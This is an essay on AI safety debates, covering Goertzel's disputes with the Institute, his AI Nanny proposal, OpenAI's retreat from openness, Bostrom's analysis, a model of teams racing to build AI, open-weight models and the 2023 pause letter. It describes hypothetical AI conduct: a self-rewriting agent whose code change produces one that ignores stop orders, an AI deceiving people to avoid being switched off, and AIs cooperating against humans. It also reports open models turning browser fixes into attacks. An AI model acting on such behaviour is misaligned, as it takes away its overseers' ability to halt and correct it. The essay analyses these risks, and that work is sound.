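Luke Muehlhauser, then the Institute's executive director, answered Goertzel in a written exchange, *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012). Muehlhauser conceded that the Scary Idea was a common view at the Institute and that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it that satisfied him. He planned to work through the argument and write up whatever he still believed afterwards.

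Goertzel was particularly tired of arguments about random minds. By his account, Anna Salamon of the Institute told his students at Rutgers University in 2010 that a superhuman AGI without an explicit theory of friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity. When he asked why, she said a mind picked at random had practically no chance of being friendly. He replied that nobody was proposing to build one at random. He planned to give a roughly human-like mind friendly-looking goals and raise it among people. A draft paper, *Concepts are Difficult, and Unfriendliness is the Default*, addressed his objection in March 2012.

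Goertzel is right that a randomly chosen mind is irrelevant, but aiming at a friendly one helps only as far as its builders can control the result. He told Shapira that his children aren't random children, and that raising three of them to be kind adults was not that hard. Shapira answered that it's difficult to know how much of their kindness was built in. Goertzel accepted that the capacity for kindness is innate in a child and that an AI's designers would have to supply it, which the Institute thought nobody knew how to do.

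In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012), Muehlhauser and Goertzel discussed what a superintelligence would want. Muehlhauser expected it to seek resources whatever its goal, by the argument Bostrom called instrumental convergence, and to find ways around rules that obstructed it. Goertzel thought this followed only if machines evolved in competition with one another. He proposed an "Interdependency Thesis", that in practice a mind's level of intelligence strongly affects which goals it is likely to have. He expected a superintelligence built to calculate the digits of π to end up with a less idiotic goal, though one reader pointed out that some intelligent people are obsessed with π.

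Muehlhauser's argument was the stronger one in this exchange, because it depends only on a machine being able to plan. In a LessWrong thread about the essay, *Ben Goertzel* (2010), some readers hoped that a superintelligence would at least keep people as trading partners, since even an inefficient partner can be worth trading with. Others replied that this holds only if the stronger party can't turn the weaker one into something more productive.

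Goertzel ended by saying that people need only a rough intuition to start a project, but a very strong argument to stop someone else's. He admitted that his belief in a benevolent OpenCog was mostly intuition. Max More's proactionary principle also puts the burden of proof on those who want to stop a project.

### Learning by building

Goertzel proposed building weak systems first, such as artificial toddlers, scientists' helpers and robot butlers. Researchers would study the systems' ethics and thinking and develop a theory from the results. Humanity would then decide collectively whether to go on to superintelligence, pause, or build a machine to guard against dangerous technology.

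Goertzel has since found more evidence that theory alone isn't enough. He told Shapira that he had spent much of the previous year trying to prove that an AI's goals would survive if it changed its own code. He convinced himself that a compassionate superintelligence would probably stay compassionate, because it could simulate the effects of a change before making it. He couldn't show the same for a machine of barely human intelligence, or show that a nasty machine would become kind. The early machines therefore matter most, and people will have to learn about them by experiment.

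But he now expects there to be much less time to learn. He thinks a human-level AGI would become significantly superhuman within six to twelve months, perhaps faster. That would hardly be enough time for humanity to hold the collective discussion he wanted in 2010. He also told Shapira that a benevolent, democratic world government to set the pace was a pleasant idea for science fiction.

Openness is meant to make the experiments more useful. Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, accept that a way to guarantee friendliness is unlikely to be found, but deny that the only options are therefore to hold AGI back or develop it recklessly. Open-source programmers have long argued that the more people read a program, the sooner somebody notices its faults. Goertzel also joined Bill Hibbard in an article and petition for transparent AI. Hibbard wanted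 governments to regulate AI, and it is hard for the public to demand good rules for work that is kept secret.

Goertzel's political argument is stronger. He worries most about the period when machines are about as clever as people and their owners still control them. He asked Shapira whether it was more frightening for groups in every country to pursue their own ends with such machines or for Trump, Xi and Putin each to control a large one. In a secret project, a few people choose the machine's goals, and outsiders may learn of a bad choice only when it's too late to object.

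### The case for secret development

In 2010 Goertzel said he worried much more about "nasty humans" using early AGIs for massive destruction than about hard takeoffs. The case for secrecy starts from the fact that open development gives those people the code too.

Building a good superintelligence takes two kinds of knowledge: how to make a mind powerful and how to give it the right goals. The Institute thought the second was much harder to acquire. Anyone who publishes the first kind early lets other people build powerful machines before anyone can make them safe, and can't take the knowledge back. Goertzel saw that this followed from the Scary Idea, and wrote that people who fully accepted the idea should not publish papers on how to build AGI.

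A careful project that keeps its methods secret can also use its lead for testing, whereas if it publishes everything, its rivals catch up and it has to hurry. Those who expect a hard takeoff therefore have a reason to prefer one careful project to many open ones, because the first machine to take off would determine the outcome. By 2018 the Institute, now called MIRI, was keeping most of its new research private by default.

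This plan's weakness is that outsiders can't tell whether the secret group is careful or has discovered anything. Goertzel had often heard hints that the Institute was hiding great discoveries about Friendly AI, which he doubted but couldn't disprove. In his review article *Superintelligence*, Goertzel (2015) took Bostrom to be suggesting that governments might restrict advanced AI work to a small set of approved researchers. That would at least make the group answer to somebody, but it would also create the concentration of power that Goertzel most wants to avoid.

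### A flaw in a published design

Goertzel's colleagues recently had a small problem of this kind with OmegaClaw, an experimental agent that combines a language model with a separate long-term memory and can rewrite its own code during a conversation. It sometimes disabled itself with a bad change, so the developers now have it clone itself and test each change on the clone first. They have published the code, so anyone can run it.

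A much more capable successor might use this test to check whether the clone still works, but not whether it still obeys an order to stop. Sooner or later, a change would pass the test and produce an agent that ignores the order.

Suppose ten developers would take 100 weeks on average to find the flaw. If they publish the code, a thousand outsiders also run the agent, each searching a tenth as hard as a developer.

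| | Secret | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Search effort, in full-time developers | 10 | 110 |
| Average time to find the flaw | 100 weeks | 9 weeks |
| Copies running until then | 10 | 1,010 |
| Total running time with the flaw | 1,000 weeks | About 9,200 weeks |

With publication, people find the flaw eleven times as fast, but they run the faulty agent for nine times as long in total before finding it. This is worthwhile if an agent that won't stop only wastes an afternoon, because developers learn of the problem while machines are still weak. If every week of running carries a small chance of a disaster for everyone, publication is nine times as dangerous. Publishing reduces that danger only if the average outsider searches harder than the average developer. If fifty more people search full-time for something to exploit, they have a 31% chance of finding the flaw first.

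Once someone reports the flaw, any competent programmer can repair the published version, even if the original developers refuse. Only the secret project's own staff can repair the secret version, and its leaders might ship it with the flaw. But the staff can correct all ten copies in a day, whereas nobody can make the thousand strangers running the published version install an update, and anyone who wants an agent that nobody can stop will leave the flaw in.

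A decentralised network makes this last problem worse, because a network that no owner can seize also has no owner who can recall a dangerous program. Goertzel says OmegaClaw isn't clever enough to be dangerous except by helping people do foolish things, and his argument for publishing is convincing for such systems. For stronger ones, he would need a rule about when to stop publishing and somebody with the power to enforce it.

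### What OpenCog and SingularityNET have delivered

In January 2012 Goertzel thought the OpenCog design was perhaps half implemented. It combined logical reasoning, automated program-writing and other methods, and he expected the finished system to begin as a childlike mind that needed teaching. Since 2017 he has developed AGI software through SingularityNET, which is building a network where AI programs can run and pay one another without a central owner.

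Goertzel told Shapira that the results by 2026 were mostly infrastructure. Hyperon, his current open-source framework for AGI, had taken three years to build and "now basically works", and his team was moving two decades of prototypes onto it. He said OmegaClaw was the first practical system in his AGI career to do much more than he thought he had put into it. Much of its ability comes from standard language models. It was still a prototype, and he expected a version ready for companies around the end of the summer.

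That is a modest result for a programme that began before the present AI companies existed. In talks around 2007 Goertzel said human-level AGI was possible in ten years "if we really, really try", and he blames the delay on the people who controlled funding. He is probably right that OpenCog was short of money. But the decentralised route hasn't yet produced a leading system, so nobody has tested whether decentralisation would make one safer.

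Goertzel hopes to use the processors in everyone's phones and laptops and to attract volunteers as the Linux operating system did. This approach is better suited to a network of small agents than to training a large model, which still takes a data centre. His team is working on another learning method, predictive coding, which he hopes will let models keep learning while people use them. Researchers have not yet applied it on a large scale.

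SingularityNET also has a financial interest in decentralisation, because its digital tokens are likely to be worth more if more people believe that AGI has to run on a decentralised network. It launched its token in 2017, and in 2024 this merged with two others to become ASI. The ASI tokens had a total market value of $541 million when Goertzel spoke to Shapira. SingularityNET pays developers partly from tokens it kept in reserve. Goertzel imagines professional customers paying perhaps $500 a month for an AI service, with the system converting their dollars into ASI tokens behind the scenes.

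Goertzel wanted decentralised AI about twenty years before the token existed, so his financial interest in it can't explain why he holds the view. That interest is still a reason to want independent evidence of what the platform can do. Who holds the tokens and runs the machines also matters to investors, since a few large holders could dominate a network that has no official owner.

### The AI Nanny

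A year after the Scary Idea essay, Goertzel made a proposal that sounds like the opposite of open and decentralised AGI. *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) described a single machine, somewhat more intelligent than people, that would watch the whole world through surveillance systems and control a huge force of robots. It would work to end disease, involuntary death and scarcity, and prevent any technology that threatened its work. It would also have strong inhibitions against changing its goals, rapidly increasing its own intelligence, or doing anything a large majority of people would oppose. Within 200 years it would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI. Until then it would limit the singularity to what Max More had called a surge.

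Goertzel called the idea of an AI nanny odious and compared it to government, which he also disliked but thought necessary. He argued that nobody can halt technology, that it lets ever smaller groups do ever greater damage, and that people can't monitor it well enough on their own. He thought such a nanny would be much easier to build than a superintelligence that reliably stayed friendly. He developed the proposal in a 2012 paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*.

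According to the wiki article *Nanny AI*, Muehlhauser and Salamon replied that building a safe nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of Friendly AI. Goertzel answered that the nanny wouldn't radically rewrite itself, so its makers could avoid the hardest problem, which was keeping an AI's goals stable through such rewriting. The nanny would still have to understand its instructions correctly, and he admitted that it might misinterpret even the instruction to listen when people told it that it was wrong. He wrote "Oops" about the possibility that someone would notice a fatal flaw after it took control.

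Goertzel defended the nanny by saying that a machine designed to pursue certain goals has no reason to change them. A few months later he told Muehlhauser that a superintelligence with a stupid goal would probably drift away from it. He could reconcile these claims by saying that the nanny has more sensible goals and is much less intelligent. But designers who can make sensible goals last for 200 years can presumably make foolish ones last too.

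The nanny proposal fits his case for openness only in part. He wanted an "open, international, democratic" community to build the nanny, partly so that nobody could hide a secret password in it. Once running, though, it would have to stop independent developers from building a rival superintelligence, however openly they worked. His reasons for the nanny also conflict with his reasons for decentralisation. He wants decentralisation because he fears powerful rulers, but he proposed the nanny because he feared small groups with powerful technology. If small groups are the greater danger, that is a reason not to publish the code for AGI.

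### Hugo de Garis and the 2026 debates

Goertzel's friend Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher, doesn't expect either open development or an AI nanny to save humanity. In his book *The Artilect War*, he predicts a conflict between "Cosmists", who want to build godlike machines, and "Terrans", who put human survival first. He thinks the Terrans would have to attack before the machines were finished, and that the war could kill billions of people. He mostly sympathises with the Cosmists, because he sees no reason to regret being replaced by something more intelligent and perhaps kinder.

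De Garis later considered a third group, the "Cyborgists", who hope to avoid the choice by merging with machines. He thinks they are deluding themselves. He reckons that physics would allow a grain of sand to compute far more than the whole human race does, so the human part of a merged mind would soon hardly matter. Goertzel agrees about the grain of sand, but he wants everyone to be free to merge with machines or stay human. In 2011 he hoped to make several copies of himself so that he could do both.

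Open development could make de Garis's war less likely, because Terrans who could inspect the work would have less reason to attack out of suspicion. It could also make the war more likely, because if thousands of groups had the code, a Terran government would have no single party to negotiate with, and an agreement with the largest companies wouldn't stop the rest.

Meetup lists both men among the speakers at Future Day 2026, held from 2 to 4 March. Goertzel had already answered Yudkowsky and Soares in a 2025 essay, accusing Yudkowsky of "treating intelligence as pure mathematical optimization". He told Shapira that Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is "dishonest and misleading", though he accepted that it is probably true in principle. He objects that the likely combinations of intelligence and goals matter more than the possible ones. He expects separate superintelligences to find cooperation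 more efficient than fighting. He also expects them to share their thoughts so freely that they become a "mindplex", something between a society and a single mind, though he conceded that a mindplex could be malevolent too.

Shapira asked Goertzel whether he would double the speed of everyone's AI research or slow it down. Goertzel said he would speed it up, because he thinks he can reach AGI before the big companies and the Chinese government, and would still be ahead if everyone moved twice as fast. If he is wrong about being ahead, the speed-up would bring forward the outcome he fears most, in which a few companies or governments control the first AGI. He does not expect to raise as much money as Anthropic or OpenAI, so his lead would have to come from better ideas and a large community of volunteers.

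## Bostrom's analysis of openness, and the test of OpenAI and open weights

Goertzel never had enough money to test whether building advanced AI in the open makes it safer. In December 2015 OpenAI, a much richer group, promised to try. OpenAI (2015) introduced itself as a non-profit laboratory with a billion dollars in pledges, and wrote that AI should be "an extension of individual human wills" and "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". It said it would encourage its researchers to publish papers and code, and would share any patents with the world. A day after the launch, MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same sentence about AI with the ending "as is possible safely". The version now on OpenAI's website omits "safely".

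Elon Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's co-chairs, feared that one company, such as Google, would own an AI far more powerful than any other. Altman told the journalist Steven Levy that most people are good and together contain the bad ones, and he expected many AIs to do the same. Max More had distrusted concentrated power for similar reasons, though mainly in governments.

The founders were more guarded in their private emails, which are collected in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. In May 2015 Altman told Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. In November he proposed bylaws requiring board approval before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity.

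### Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral

Six days after OpenAI launched, the blogger Scott Alexander's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) compared its founders to people so afraid of a nuclear monopoly that they invent a bomb anyone can build from car parts, then send the instructions to every household.

He described AI development as a race between Dr. Good, who will test his machine for as long as it takes, and Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first. Testing takes time, so Dr. Amoral wins any fair race. Dr. Good can test carefully and still win only if he is well ahead, and he loses that lead if he publishes his work.

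Alexander's argument depends on a hard takeoff and on AI being difficult to control. He agreed that if machines improve slowly and are easy to control, many groups will have roughly equal ones and OpenAI's plan makes sense. But if a machine goes from the intelligence of a cow to far above that of a human within months, nobody has time to establish a balance of power.

He also thought monopoly was much less bad than extinction. Governments break up companies that grow too powerful, and he would accept even Google ruling the world if the alternative was extinction. This is the weakest part of the essay. The government that restrains Google might keep the machine for itself, one of the outcomes Goertzel fears most. Extinction is worse than dictatorship, but a sensible choice also depends on how likely each is.

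*A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, a reply on Bill Hibbard's website, grants that open code might help Dr. Amoral. It argues that a machine has to interact with the world to gain knowledge, so early human-level systems would be hard to hide and governments could find and stop them. Finding and stopping them would require governments to inspect laboratories, which OpenAI couldn't arrange by publishing its code.

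On 2 January 2016, when OpenAI was three weeks old, somebody sent Alexander's essay to Musk, who forwarded it to his colleagues. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, answered the same morning that it would make sense to become less open as AI got closer. He wrote that "open" meant everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied, "Yup."

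### Six kinds of openness

Bostrom (2017) pointed out in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that a laboratory can be open about some things and closed about others. Krakovna (2016) had also asked, in *Clopen AI*, which parts of AI research should be open and which closed. Bostrom judged each kind of openness by its effect on two problems. The control problem is how to make an AI do what its designers intend, and the political problem is how to get the people who control the AI to use it for the common good.

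| Openness about | Near term | Long term |
|---|---|---|
| Science | Ideas spread, and research probably speeds up | A closer race, with less time for safety, but less chance that one group takes everything |
| Source code | More people use existing methods at almost no cost; weapons code is an exception | As for science, and rival systems may share the same flaw |
| Data | Much like science, with added privacy problems | Much like science, though it is unclear which data will matter |
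| Safety techniques | Good | Good, if they reveal little else |
| Capabilities | Good | Mixed: people can prepare, and governments can step in, but the race may get worse |
| Goals and governance | Good | Good, because rivals who expect to share the benefits have less reason to hurry |

Bostrom's main worry was that openness would make the AI race closer. If everyone has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate the leader from the rest. Suppose the leader needs six more months to install a safeguard, or the safe version of its AI runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one. If several rivals are close behind, one of them will probably go ahead without the safeguard.

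He also doubted that many AIs would keep one another in check for humanity's benefit. Modern humans competed with each other for thousands of years, and this did nothing to save the other human species. If the AIs descend from the same published code, they may all fail in the same way.

Bostrom wrote that openness makes it less likely that a small group will monopolise AI, but he noted an exception, which he illustrated with a simple model in which building an AI takes several key ideas. In the model, a lone researcher has a 9.5% chance of finding any one idea within a year, and a team of ten has a 63% chance. If three ideas are needed and everyone works in secret, the team is about 290 times as likely as the lone researcher to find all three. If two of the ideas are public, the team is less than seven times as likely to find the third. Publication therefore helps the lone researcher most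 when only one idea is missing and computing power is plentiful.

As in Bostrom's papers on delay, the answer depends partly on whose interests count. A closer race also gives people now alive a better chance of getting some share of an enormous fortune.

Bostrom considered a laboratory that starts out open and closes later. It would get the early benefits, and most of what it had published would have spread anyway by the time the race became dangerous. But a policy that the laboratory can reverse does not guarantee that it will share its power. OpenAI's leaders had privately settled on this policy a year earlier, and Greg Brockman, another founder, drafted a mild caveat to that effect for Wired in March 2016. Anyone who joined or supported OpenAI because it would prevent a monopoly was relying on a promise that its leaders expected to limit.

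### A race between two teams

Bostrom's fear of a closer race had a mathematical version. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI, using four quantities:

- *c* is a team's capability, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum, µ.
- *s* is the safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
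- *n* is the number of teams.
- *e* is enmity, from 0 (a team doesn't care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

Each team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's at 1 − e and a disaster at 0. Each team picks the safety level s that is best for it, given the others' choices.

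In an example with two teams, e = 1 and µ = 2, team A has a capability of 1.5 and team B has 1.2. If both choose complete safety, A wins by 0.5 to 0.2 and nothing goes wrong.

Now suppose both teams know both capabilities. B gets nothing if A wins, so it is willing to drop every precaution, which would give it a score of 1.2. To keep B from overtaking it, A has to cut its safety to 0.3, so it still wins but with a 70% chance of disaster.

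Under the formulas, if each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level equal to half that capability. A chooses 0.75 and B chooses 0.6, so A wins with a 25% chance of disaster.

If neither team knows even its own capability, both choose complete safety. Cutting safety by 0.01 would raise a team's chance of winning by half a percentage point, but it would also add a one-percentage-point risk of disaster to the half of races the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss cancel out, so the team has no reason to make the cut.

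These are the risks of disaster averaged over all possible capabilities:

| | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, half the enmity | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, half the range of capability | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge is dangerous here because a leader that sees a close rival also sees how much safety it must give up to stay in front. A leader that sees a distant rival can be more careful, but in these examples the added safety doesn't make up for the added danger in close races. Armstrong and his colleagues found some exceptions. When enmity is low and cutting corners brings a large advantage, it can be safer for teams to know everything than to know only their own capability.

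Publishing science and code would make the teams more alike, as in the third row, or increase their number, as in the fourth. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* applies the same reasoning, arguing that OpenAI made Google's DeepMind more dangerous by becoming a credible competitor.

The result depends most on the assumption that each added unit of safety slows a team by the same amount. If customers or regulators reject unsafe systems, precautions can help a team win. The model also assumes that the first AI determines the whole outcome, that only the winner can cause a disaster, and that no smaller accident frightens the teams beforehand. Real companies have sold several generations of AI and have had time to react to failures, so the model has described them poorly so far. It would fit much better if one system could put its owner permanently ahead.

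Its advice about secrecy is also hard to follow. Companies advertise their test scores, so rivals already know roughly how advanced their systems are. Two countries also can't verify an agreement to slow down if each hides its progress. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledged that secrecy can interfere with building trust.

### What OpenAI stopped sharing

OpenAI changed its promise before it stopped publishing. In its founding statement, OpenAI wrote about distributing AI itself, but on a later mission page it said it would distribute "AGI's benefits" as widely as possible. By OpenAI's own account, its leaders realised in early 2017 that AGI would require billions of dollars a year, and by the end of that year they had decided to create a for-profit company.

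By 2023 OpenAI was publishing very little about how its best models worked. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives no details of the model's size, hardware, training data or training method, citing competition and safety. Sutskever told Fortune (2023) that competition was the main reason, and that safety would become an important one as models grew more capable. In an interview with The Verge, quoted in Fortune (2023), he said of the company's earlier openness, "Flat out, we were wrong," and argued that AGI would be too potent to share.

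Outsiders can't infer a company's motive from its secrecy, because fear of rivals alone would lead it to hide much the same things as fear of a catastrophe alone. Sutskever's 2016 email suggests that the safety argument was not an excuse invented later, but in it he also gives recruitment as the reason for being open in the first place.

After Musk sued, OpenAI (2024) quoted that email to show that he had known the mission "did not imply open-sourcing AGI". The passage it quoted in the body of its post stops just before the remark about recruitment. OpenAI also said that Musk, who had warned against concentrated power, had asked for majority ownership and initial control of the board. OpenAI was defending itself against his lawsuit, so its account is not neutral.

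OpenAI argues that it keeps its promise by giving hundreds of millions of people free access to its tools. Free access spreads the benefits, but it isn't what Musk and Altman described in 2015. A user of ChatGPT can't inspect or change the model, or keep it if the company withdraws it, so the power stays with OpenAI.

The company has partly returned to openness since then. In August 2025 it released gpt-oss, a family of models whose weights anyone can download, as Hugging Face's *Welcome GPT OSS, the new open-source model family from OpenAI!* (2025) announced. But it has become less open with its strongest models. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval*, reported that the Trump administration reviewed GPT-5.6 before the public could use it. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical"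 level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI said that Astra needed stronger safeguards before release.

### How far behind open models are

Open weights are a better test of the 2015 argument than ChatGPT is, because anyone with the hardware can run and alter an open-weight model without asking its maker. Accelerationists now defend releasing weights for much the same reason Musk and Altman gave.

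The best open models are only months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the average lag at three months in October 2025 and found a four-month lag for early 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated on 3 December that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, was 93 days behind the closed leaders. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

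The true gap is probably larger. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) warned that closed companies sometimes hold back their strongest models, which leaves those models out of the comparison. Public tests may also overstate how well open models perform, since developers can train on the questions, deliberately or by accident. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 tests and gives a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found a lag of six to seven months on cybersecurity in October 2026.

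A lead of a few months doesn't give one company a monopoly, which supports OpenAI's founders, but it also leaves little time for caution, as Bostrom argued. Many of the pauses he recommended in 2026 last longer than that, so a model anyone can download might catch up with the leader before the pause ended.

Open weights have spread the use of AI much more widely than the ability to make it. Training a leading open model still takes a large data centre, and Bostrom had predicted that computing power would matter more once everyone shared the same algorithms. The companies releasing the best open models are Chinese, and Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, treats these models as a cheaper rival to America's closed ones. This competition weakens the American companies' hold on the market, but power is still concentrated if the public depends on a few Chinese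 companies for its next model.

### Misuse and safety research

The clearest recent evidence of danger comes from computer security. Firefox's developers publish fixes to the browser's code before users receive the update, so an attacker can work out the flaw from the fix and exploit it in the meantime. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an experiment from October 2026 in which the open model GLM 5.3 turned such fixes into attacks that needed only one click from the victim. The attacks worked on six Firefox releases and cost about $1,000 each.

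This counts against the idea that many good AIs will restrain a few bad users. The defenders had already found and fixed the flaw, and were slow only in delivering the update. More AIs on their side would not have helped unless those AIs also got updates to users faster.

Much less is known about what criminals have done than about what the experiment shows they could do. A company that runs a closed model can search its records for suspicious requests and block the customer. Nobody keeps such records for a model running on a private computer, so a small number of known crimes is weak evidence that few have occurred. Governments test what the models can do instead. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a test of whether an open model, given a flaw, can build a complete attack that exploits it.

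Open weights also help safety researchers. A researcher who has the weights can watch a model's internal activity, retrain it and repeat someone else's experiment, and most companies don't let outsiders do this with closed models. The AI agents at Anthropic that reduced ten measurable faults worked on small open models. The Firefox experiment is another example, since a company's filters on a closed model might have blocked the attacks before anyone learned they were possible.

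Much of this research doesn't need the newest models, because small or year-old ones are good enough for developing methods, while attackers gain more from the newest. That favours releasing weights late and giving selected outsiders supervised access to the strongest systems in the meantime. But some faults, such as skilful deception of testers, may appear only in the most capable models, and late release would mean fewer independent people looking for them.

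### Why nobody can recall a release

A model's weights are a file of numbers. Once people have downloaded the file, they can run the model without contacting the developer and retrain it to answer requests it used to refuse. As with Goertzel's OmegaClaw, the developer can publish a correction but can't make anyone install it. If a thousand people have the file and each is 99% likely to delete it when asked, the chance that all of them do is about 1 in 23,000.

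Bostrom noted in 2017 that if closing is harder than opening, a project that starts out open gives up a valuable option. A company that keeps its model weights closed can still publish them later, but it can't take them back once they are out. Bostrom's point applies far more strongly to a finished model than to a scientific paper, because the paper's readers still have to train a model themselves.

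If open models stay six to seven months behind on cybersecurity, one could match Astra's September 2026 abilities by March or April 2027. Defenders have until then to repair what they can. A cautious developer could give them longer by holding back its weights, but only if every other developer able to build such a model does the same. Suppose there are ten such developers, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding that its model is safe to release. The chance that at least one releases its model is 65%.

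## Transhumanist answers to the 2023 call for a six-month pause

A developer that holds back a dangerous model achieves little if a rival soon releases one like it. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on every AI laboratory to join a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The institute, which the physicist Max Tegmark co-founded, works to reduce large-scale risks from technology.

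Transhumanists disagreed about the pause letter. Max More and Ray Kurzweil opposed a pause, while Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that he hadn't signed because the letter asked for too little. David Wood of London Futurists wanted greater caution than More did but didn't want to stop all development. He and More spent part of June 2023 arguing about how to estimate the risk.

### What the institute asked for

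The institute wanted a pause that outsiders could verify and every important developer would join. If the laboratories wouldn't agree quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules strict enough to make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The institute also wanted new regulators, tracking of large concentrations of computing power, and liability for harm caused by AI.

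The pause would have applied only to training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, so other AI research could have continued and existing products could have stayed on the market. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute's staff explained that governments or companies could define this limit by the amount of computation used in training, which only a few developers could afford to exceed. They conceded that the reforms they wanted would take longer than six months. They cited the 1975 Asilomar conference as a precedent, where biologists who had halted some experiments with recombinant DNA agreed on rules for resuming them. But those biologists stopped before companies had much money at stake, whereas AI companies were already competing for customers in 2023.

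None of the leading companies paused. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told an interviewer that AI needed regulation but did not endorse a moratorium, and Fortune (2023) reported that Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were "racing ahead". The letter had 27,565 signatures by early May and eventually more than 31,000. Six months after publishing it, Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) that he had never expected it to stop the companies and that their executives were caught in a "race to the bottom". The blogger thezvi had written in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter* that a pause was important "almost entirely for its symbolic value" and as groundwork for later action.

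### Objections to a pause

Kurzweil (2023), in *My opinion on delaying AI development for large language models*, gave three reasons for not signing the letter. He found the phrase "more powerful than GPT-4" too vague, he expected those who paused to fall far behind those who didn't, and he didn't want to delay progress in medicine, education and renewable energy. He had shown concern for safety by helping to write the 2017 Asilomar AI Principles, which the letter quoted. He thought a "more tailored" approach could deal with the dangers, but he didn't describe one.

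A limit on training computation would have answered his first objection, but his second was harder to answer. The institute's staff replied that six months was too short for anyone to catch up, which was perhaps true in 2023. By late 2025, the best open models were about three months behind the best closed ones, so a developer that ignored such a pause could have taken the lead.

Max More called the six-month moratorium "a terrible idea" in his article "Against AI Doomerism, For AI Progress", and thought tougher measures were even worse. Cannon (2023) reports in *AI Apocalypse* that More argued people had predicted global disasters for centuries and had always been wrong, so they should demand strong evidence before believing in another. This is a reason to distrust people who predict disaster, but only a weak reason to think the world is safe, because any civilisation that still exists will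 find that all past predictions of its end were wrong.

He also expected China and Russia to ignore a pause, and suggested that companies keep some of their research confidential so that bad actors couldn't catch up. He still preferred many simultaneous experiments to a central plan, as he had in 1998, but outsiders learn much less from confidential experiments.

More also warned of a "hardware overhang", a sudden jump in capabilities if chips keep improving during a pause. Bostrom shares this fear. Suppose the computing power available for the largest training run doubles every six months. After a six-month pause, developers could make a run twice as large as the last one, a step they would have taken anyway. After a five-year pause, they could make one about a thousand times as large. The objection is therefore serious for the indefinite halt Yudkowsky wanted, but not for the six-month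 pause in the letter.

Lincoln Cannon, a Mormon transhumanist, agreed with Yudkowsky that AI was dangerous but, like More, opposed a moratorium. He thought secretive organisations would keep developing AI anyway, especially as hardware became cheaper, and he wanted to spread power more widely instead. Transhumanists who thought AI was dangerous could still oppose a pause if they doubted it would work.

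The libertarian magazine Reason (2023) objected to a different part of the letter, the institute's demand that developers build powerful AI only once they were confident that its effects would be positive and its risks manageable. Reason argued that this required "nearly perfect foresight", which people have never had. The demand also put the burden of proof on innovators, the reverse of More's proactionary principle.

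### Eight conditions for doom

More set out his own view of the risk in a longer essay, "Existential Risk vs. Existential Opportunity". Wood (2023), in *The rise of AI*, published a reply on 23 June. By Wood's account, More listed eight conditions that must all hold before AI could cause a catastrophe:

1. The AI has real intelligence.
2. It is "agentic", meaning that it has goals and acts on them without waiting for instructions.
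3. It can act effectively in the world.
4. People can't control it.
5. It is unique, with no rival AIs to restrain it.
6. Its morality is alien to ours.
7. It can improve itself.
8. It can deceive people, who would otherwise notice its intentions and switch it off.

More took the list from the essayist Rohit Krishnan. In Strange Loop Canon's *Artificial General Intelligence and how (much) to worry about it*, Krishnan modelled it on the Drake equation, which multiplies a series of factors to estimate the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy. Krishnan also included a ninth condition, that the AI develops too fast for people to correct it. He estimated a lower risk than most forecasters did. But worries about AI safety had seemed silly to him at first, and he wrote that listing the conditions had made him "vastly more sympathetic" to people with those worries.

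Not all eight conditions are necessary. At a 2024 workshop described in *Notes from BGI24* (Wood 2024), participants pointed out that a person can use a passive AI to pursue his own goals, and the two together then act as an agent. If that person wants to kill people, the AI doesn't need an alien morality either. The AI need not be unique, because several AIs might cooperate against people, or ruin the planet while competing with one another. It also wouldn't need to deceive its owners if they saw the danger but kept it running for fear of a rival.

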